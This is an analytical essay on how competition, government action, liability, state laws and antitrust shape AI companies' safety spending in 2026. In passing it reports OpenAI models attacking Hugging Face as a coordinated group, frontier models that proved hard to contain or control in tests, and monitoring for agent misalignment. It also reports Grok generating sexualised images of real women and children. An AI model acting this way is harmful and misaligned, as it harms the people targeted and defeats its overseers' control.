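After June, the two leading American companies visibly did more safety work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI already used an AI system to review the actions and reasoning of its internal coding agents. By October, it was also monitoring every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

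Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei had by then also stopped the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lotz (2026) describes this waiting period as an experiment in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

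Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees from the teams that build and run its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). A hundred people would be about 4% of Anthropic's workforce at the end of 2025, and probably a smaller share of its current one. But because these employees would otherwise have been building the next product, the company is giving up more than it would by hiring 100 new safety researchers.

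The value of the delay depends on what one measures. Ortutay quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated that the delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the group's forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect.

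In the same model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, AI that matches the best human researchers would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all office work about four weeks later. Lifland's figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI research speeds itself up, but they help distinguish a delay that is expensive for the company from one that gives the world more time. The delay still gives Anthropic six more weeks for security and alignment work.

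Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. This is only weak evidence for the business case, because it reflects one day's trading in shares that had been on the market for less than two weeks. Nolan also reports rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, though the company had not confirmed them. Some investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be unusually powerful.

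Anthropic also had the money to wait. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its prospectus, it had $131 billion in cash, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion. It was therefore far from the point where a careful company has no profit left to give up. A poorer developer that cared as much about safety might not have been able to wait.

### What evaluators and employees think

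In October, METR published reviews of both companies. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their makers' intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

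Two days later METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI used in July to watch its internal AI agents. Neither review measured whether safety work had shrunk. Both companies had to give METR considerable access, which a company trying to hide cuts would avoid. But if the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, the same amount of safety work will protect people less as the models improve.

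Some employees think AI models have advanced faster than safety precautions. Axios reported on 24 November that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

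Both companies have also lost safety researchers. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he says talking to METR was part of the job.

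The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, the company could cut its safety work with less risk of being found out, because its staff would be afraid to speak up.

Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, according to Nolan, and some argue that the company has pushed the whole industry closer to AI that improves itself. Jacob Coxon, who resigned over safety concerns, spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading. This complicates Amodei's argument that careful companies attract the best staff, because the same people will leave publicly if they decide that the company isn't careful enough.

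### Which changes did competitors cause?

People inside the companies have blamed competition for some of these changes. OpenAI's testers blamed it for shorter tests. Doshi told TechCrunch that Google was releasing models more often to keep up with a fast-moving industry, which makes competition at least an indirect cause of the late model card. In their written policies, the companies also make some of their promises depend on what competitors do.

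For other changes, competition is only one possible explanation. OpenAI calls its team changes routine, although Jan Leike, who had co-led Superalignment, said on leaving in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A company can favour products over safety because it fears a rival or simply because it wants more revenue. Neither side in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals attributes them to a competitor. xAI never had much of a safety team, so its failing grade may reflect its owner's priorities more than its rivals' actions.

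An open-weight competitor probably sped up OpenAI's releases at least once. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model that anyone could download. Altman welcomed the new competitor in a post on X and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". The report of shortened tests at OpenAI came less than three months later. Nobody has shown that R1 caused OpenAI to shorten its tests, and R1 attracted attention for its price and ability, not because it offered dangerous help that OpenAI refused. Still, a free model can put pressure on competitors to shorten testing even when nobody downloads it to do harm.

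Safety work eroded in 2025, before the hacking models of 2026 existed, so those models can't have caused it. Companies then competed mostly with other large developers, which had safeguards of their own. After Zhipu and Moonshot released their models, Anthropic and OpenAI added monitoring, and Anthropic also moved staff and delayed training. Neither company visibly reduced its safety work in response to an unrestrained rival in the second half of 2026.

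But so much else happened in those months that the rival's effect is hard to isolate. OpenAI had a serious accident, governments were intervening in releases, and models were becoming more dangerous. Anthropic had told shareholders on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automating AI research, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had publicly declared the company unsafe shortly before its shares began trading. Amodei says that no security incident prompted the delay. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes acts because circumstances force it to, which outsiders can't easily see.

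Competition may also prevent increases in safety work that would otherwise have happened, and a record of cuts would not show this. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the American government to support an international way of slowing AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. This is too strong, since Anthropic did slow down, though only in one stage of its work and for six weeks. The employees may still be right that competition keeps a company from pausing alone for long enough to make a large difference.

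The best-graded companies are also among the richest, which fits Shleifer's idea that owners buy more ethical conduct when they can afford it. But the top three are American, have worked on AI for longer than most of the others, and keep their best models closed. Krishan (2026) interviewed Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute for *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. Tegmark declined to guess which of these factors matters, but said that people inside the companies "feel really trapped in this race" and expect competitors to take their business if they stop.

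## Can governments or agreements between companies keep safety affordable?

Anthropic and OpenAI kept their filters against hacking while governments were watching closely, so this scrutiny may be part of what makes caution worthwhile for companies. But officials don't always want caution. In 2026, one part of the American government cut Anthropic off because the company limited what its models could do, and another forced it to withdraw two of them.

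### The Pentagon punishes a refusal

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to agree, and Anthropic refused two days later.

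On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Defence contractors may not use Claude for Pentagon work either, so the penalty went beyond the lost contract. A contractor that would rather run one AI system than two now has a reason to choose another supplier for all its work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, holding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

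Competitors were ready to take the work. xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI announced its own agreement the day after Anthropic refused. OpenAI's agreement allowed all lawful uses, though OpenAI said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons.

Some consumers objected. According to figures from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower, reported by TechCrunch, American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February, compared with a usual daily change of 9%. Downloads of Claude rose 51% that day. Within days, OpenAI had added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans. This is the clearest case so far of the public rewarding a refusal, but the figures cover only one weekend, and deleting a free app costs the user nothing. Many of these users may also have been protecting themselves from government surveillance.

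A government that takes business away from a company because of its limits affects the reputation formula in the same way as an unrestrained rival. In the running example, the company makes $60 million a year by staying safe and could make $100 million by following the rival, so the threshold for q, the yearly chance of discovery, is 7.4%. If officials take away another $10 million, staying safe brings in only $50 million and the threshold rises to 0.111 × (100/50 − 1), or 11.1%.

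### Governments that wanted more caution

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had described a voluntary arrangement in which officials would see top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

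Licensing could make safety profitable, because a model that satisfies officials would reach customers sooner. But a company can only invest in meeting officials' standards if it knows what they are. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

The June order also did not restrict the competitor that most worries careful companies. Four days after Anthropic's models left the market, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. For the next two weeks, security teams could use GLM-5.2 but not Anthropic's best models.

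Regulators had more success against sexualised images. In late December 2025, users of X found that xAI's model, Grok, would edit photographs to undress women and, in some cases, children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. This is a clear case of third-party harm. xAI was also the unrestrained rival, since the other large developers mostly refused such requests.

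Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations. xAI first restricted the feature to paying subscribers, so people could still buy access to it. In mid-January it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. The European Union then added a ban on "nudification" apps to its AI Act, and the Commission announced in December that the ban had begun to apply. Companies that engage in practices the Act prohibits can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

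A careful image company now has less to fear from a competitor that sells such pictures openly in Europe. But the ban came eleven months after the scandal, even though the victims could see the harm, everybody knew which model had caused it, and hardly anyone defended the product. Help with hacking is harder to ban because defenders need it too.

### Making developers pay for harm

Courts could make carelessness expensive without anyone having to decide in advance which safeguards a model needs. Suppose that cutting safety adds some yearly chance, p, of an accident. The damages a company should expect to pay each year are

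p × t × (H or W, whichever is smaller)

where t is the chance that the victims trace the harm to the company and win in court, H is the harm, and W is the most the company can pay.

If cutting safety adds a 20% yearly chance of a cyberattack that does $300 million of damage, the expected harm is $60 million a year. The company that would gain $40 million a year by following its rival would keep its safeguards if it always had to pay for that harm. If victims win compensation only one time in ten, it expects to pay $6 million a year, and the threshold for q falls only from 7.4% to 6.3%. Courts could in principle correct for this by awarding ten times the damage whenever a victim wins.

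Larger damages don't help when the harm exceeds what the company owns. Suppose the cut instead adds a one in a thousand chance each year of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and the company could pay at most $1 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company expects to pay only $1 million. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who can't pay for all the harm they might do treat a huge loss as if it were only as large as their assets, and so take too little care. They also have less reason to buy insurance, because it would mostly cover losses they would never have paid.

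Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care owes no damages, so even a company with limited means may find it cheaper to meet the standard. In the cyberattack example, reasonable care costs $40 million a year in lost profit and saves up to $60 million in damages. In the catastrophe example, it saves only $1 million, so the company would rather take the risk.

Liability has the most influence on developers with a lot to lose. Anthropic, with $131 billion in cash, could pay for a very bad accident. A small company that publishes a model's weights could not, and neither could somebody who removes the model's refusals and passes it on. The richest developers in this market are also among the more careful ones, so liability does more to discourage them from following a careless rival's example than to stop the rival.

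An unrestrained rival may weaken the legal case against a company that copies its lack of restraint. A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. If an equally good model was free to download, the defendant can argue that the attacker would have succeeded anyway. Courts may well reject that argument when the attacker used the defendant's model.

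Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that rules set in advance work better than lawsuits when those who cause harm can't pay for it or are likely to escape being sued, and that lawsuits work better when companies understand the risks and regulators don't. AI developers know far more about their models than officials do, but the worst AI accidents would cost more than developers could pay and smaller ones are hard to trace, so neither rules nor lawsuits are enough alone.

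### What three state laws require

American states have begun to set rules in advance. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the main ones, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force from | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
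| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's sales were approaching $10 billion a year, so $1 million was less than an hour's revenue. In the running example, with a 5% chance of discovery, the expected fine is $50,000 a year, which lowers the threshold from 7.41% to 7.40%. A fine alone would have to be about $260 million to keep that company careful.

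The duty to disclose gives a company more reason to stay safe than the fine does. If the Illinois audits raised the chance of discovery from 5% to 10%, the example company would be better off staying safe even without a fine. The actual increase depends on who picks and pays the auditors, as with New York's emissions tests.

These laws also let companies decide most of what goes into their frameworks. A developer that wants to answer more dangerous requests can loosen its framework and then comply with the new version. California requires it to publish and explain the change, so staff, customers and journalists will at least find out. That deters a company that worries about its reputation, but not one that advertises its lack of restraint.

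The main duties in California and New York apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold protects start-ups from paperwork they can't afford, but revenue is a poor measure of how much harm a model can do when its developer gives it away. The threshold also exempts some relevant competitors, such as Zhipu, which had revenue of $105 million in 2025.

### Six signatures at the White House

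The federal government has preferred promises, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the term Trump now uses for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

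The accord asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models for four layers of control:

- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
- An internal team that checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls independently.
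- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal duties, though its text mentions possible "laws or regulations" later. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

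If all six companies keep their promises, none of them falls behind the other five by paying for audits. This helps because most of the erosion in 2025 happened while such companies were competing with one another. An outside auditor also makes a broken promise more likely to be discovered. But the accord, like the chemical industry's early safety code, has no penalties, so a signatory that breaks its promise risks only embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law.

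The accord also doesn't change what a company loses to a rival that never signed it. In the running example, the company recovers the $40 million only if the unrestrained rival adopts similar safeguards, so that customers who want fewer refusals can't switch to it to get them.

### Slowing down together

The "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which more than 1,200 AI employees signed in the summer, asked for a limit on the speed of AI development, which the accord leaves out. On 12 September Amodei took up the phrase in his essay and argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face as a coordinated group. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He wants to give companies time to make models safe and outside evaluators time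 to confirm it, without stopping training.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. The first is to give independent evaluators employee-like access, which a company can do alone and Anthropic has already promised. Some bank regulators similarly place supervisors inside banks. At Anthropic, the evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote "Dario is right".

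In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei's second essay, from November, also outlines American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The legislation would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would control the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

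Evaluators embedded in the companies would make the later steps more credible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an understanding to go slowly can fail when each company learns too late that the other has broken it. An embedded evaluator could notice a forbidden training run before it produced a model, whereas competitors would otherwise learn of it at release. The evaluator would need permission to tell competitors, or at least a government.

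Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, but he puts the democracies' lead over China at six to twelve months at most. If only the democracies slowed down, they could use up that lead before they had the time he wants. He would therefore keep the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. These controls might slow Chinese developers, but they may also make China's government less willing to agree to the plan's third step.

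### Why antitrust law stands in the way

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less. Six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs pay for AI subscriptions and want to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that slower progress makes the subscriptions worth less.

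According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance. It cites no leaked emails or secret meetings. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one, and his policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun working together weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and the decision to go ahead as evidence of intent.

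The plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case, because publicly agreeing with an essay falls short of making a binding deal to slow down, and Anthropic's later delay was its own decision. But the potential damages could lead a cautious lawyer to advise against attempting such a deal. Suppose a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less to each of 50 million subscribers. The loss would be $600 million a year, which the Sherman Act would triple to $1.8 billion in damages. Each company can be liable for the whole amount. A developer could therefore risk far more money by agreeing with its rivals to be careful than by breaking California's safety law.

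Companies that agree to slow down can't answer an antitrust challenge simply by saying that slowing down is safer. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose rules stopped members from competing on price. The society said that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an association couldn't defend its rules by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

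Companies can usually share methods for testing models or set technical standards with less antitrust risk, because this need not reduce competition in what they sell. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. A joint limit on the speed of progress is harder to defend under antitrust law, because it restricts what the companies compete on.

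The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that nearly all the specialists consulted by the business lobby opposed an antitrust exemption from Congress, though many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. A company can already ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) whether a planned agreement would raise antitrust problems. One specialist recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulation in advance because they thought developers had shown they couldn't be trusted to control the risk themselves.

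Congress came closer to granting an antitrust exemption than the lawsuit suggests. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but no exemption had become law by the time the plaintiffs sued. Constantin explains that the companies could not get an individual exemption in Europe, because the EU stopped granting them in 2004.

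A law that set the pace for every company would avoid most of this difficulty, because a company that obeys a legal limit isn't making a private deal with its rivals. Even the plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

### Do such rules protect the leaders?

The Trump administration has called the AI companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep challengers out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), who come from the other political direction, call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

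Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to who is proposing a slowdown. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, suggested that everyone slow down, and the leading company has the most to gain if the rankings never change.

The objection is strongest against an agreement that the leading companies design and supervise themselves. They could set requirements that suit their own methods, or use talks about safety to discuss prices and release dates. A government could reduce these risks by attending the meetings, publishing the minutes and limiting any waiver to a few named subjects.

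The argument that regulation protects the leading companies is weaker against rules that bind only the largest ones. The state laws exempt small developers from their main duties. If only the leaders slow down, everyone behind them gets a chance to catch up. Whether a pacing law protects the leaders therefore depends on whom it covers and what it limits. A limit on how advanced any model may be would hurt the leaders most, while a limit on how fast each company may improve would preserve the gaps between them.

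Exempting small companies from safety rules helps them compete, but it also lets a small company with a dangerous model undercut more careful competitors by skipping safeguards. Lawmakers could prevent this by covering every company with a dangerous model. A threshold based on what a model can do would balance these aims better than one based on revenue, although some small companies would then have to pay for expensive tests. A government could pay for those tests itself.

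### Foreign developers and downloaded models

Each of these tools works best on a company with offices, customers and money in the country that uses it.

| Tool | Does it reach a foreign developer? | Does it reach a model that people have already downloaded? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Only if the developer has assets or business that a court can reach | It can punish the developer or the user afterwards |
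| State safety laws | Only large developers, and enforcement abroad is doubtful | No |
| EU ban on nudification apps | Yes, if the developer offers the app in the EU | It can close apps and websites but not private copies |
| White House accord | No Chinese developer signed | No |
| Pacing among democracies | No | No |
| Agreement with China | Yes, if each side can check the other | No, but it could prevent later releases |

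Governments can sometimes act against a foreign developer. xAI is American, but countries in Asia and Europe blocked or investigated Grok. They could do so because xAI runs Grok on its own computers and wants users in those countries. Zhipu and Moonshot also sell access to hosted versions of their models, so a government could make them choose between adding safeguards and losing those sales, but this wouldn't affect anyone who had already saved the weights.

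Large companies would probably obey a ban on the downloaded models themselves, since they have lawyers and customers to worry about. That would return some business to careful developers, which could help their finances a good deal and make their safeguards more affordable. But attackers would go on using their copies, so the ban might do little to reduce the harm. Honest security teams would also lose a tool that attackers still had.

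Governments can still influence the next release. A company decides only once whether to publish a given set of weights, and until then its own government can regulate that decision. China's draft export controls on AI for hacking may therefore matter more for Zhipu and Moonshot than any law the American states have passed. According to Amodei, the United States and China also set up a hotline in September for reporting AI incidents. The hotline lets the two governments tell each other when a release has done damage, but it doesn't limit what either country's companies may release.
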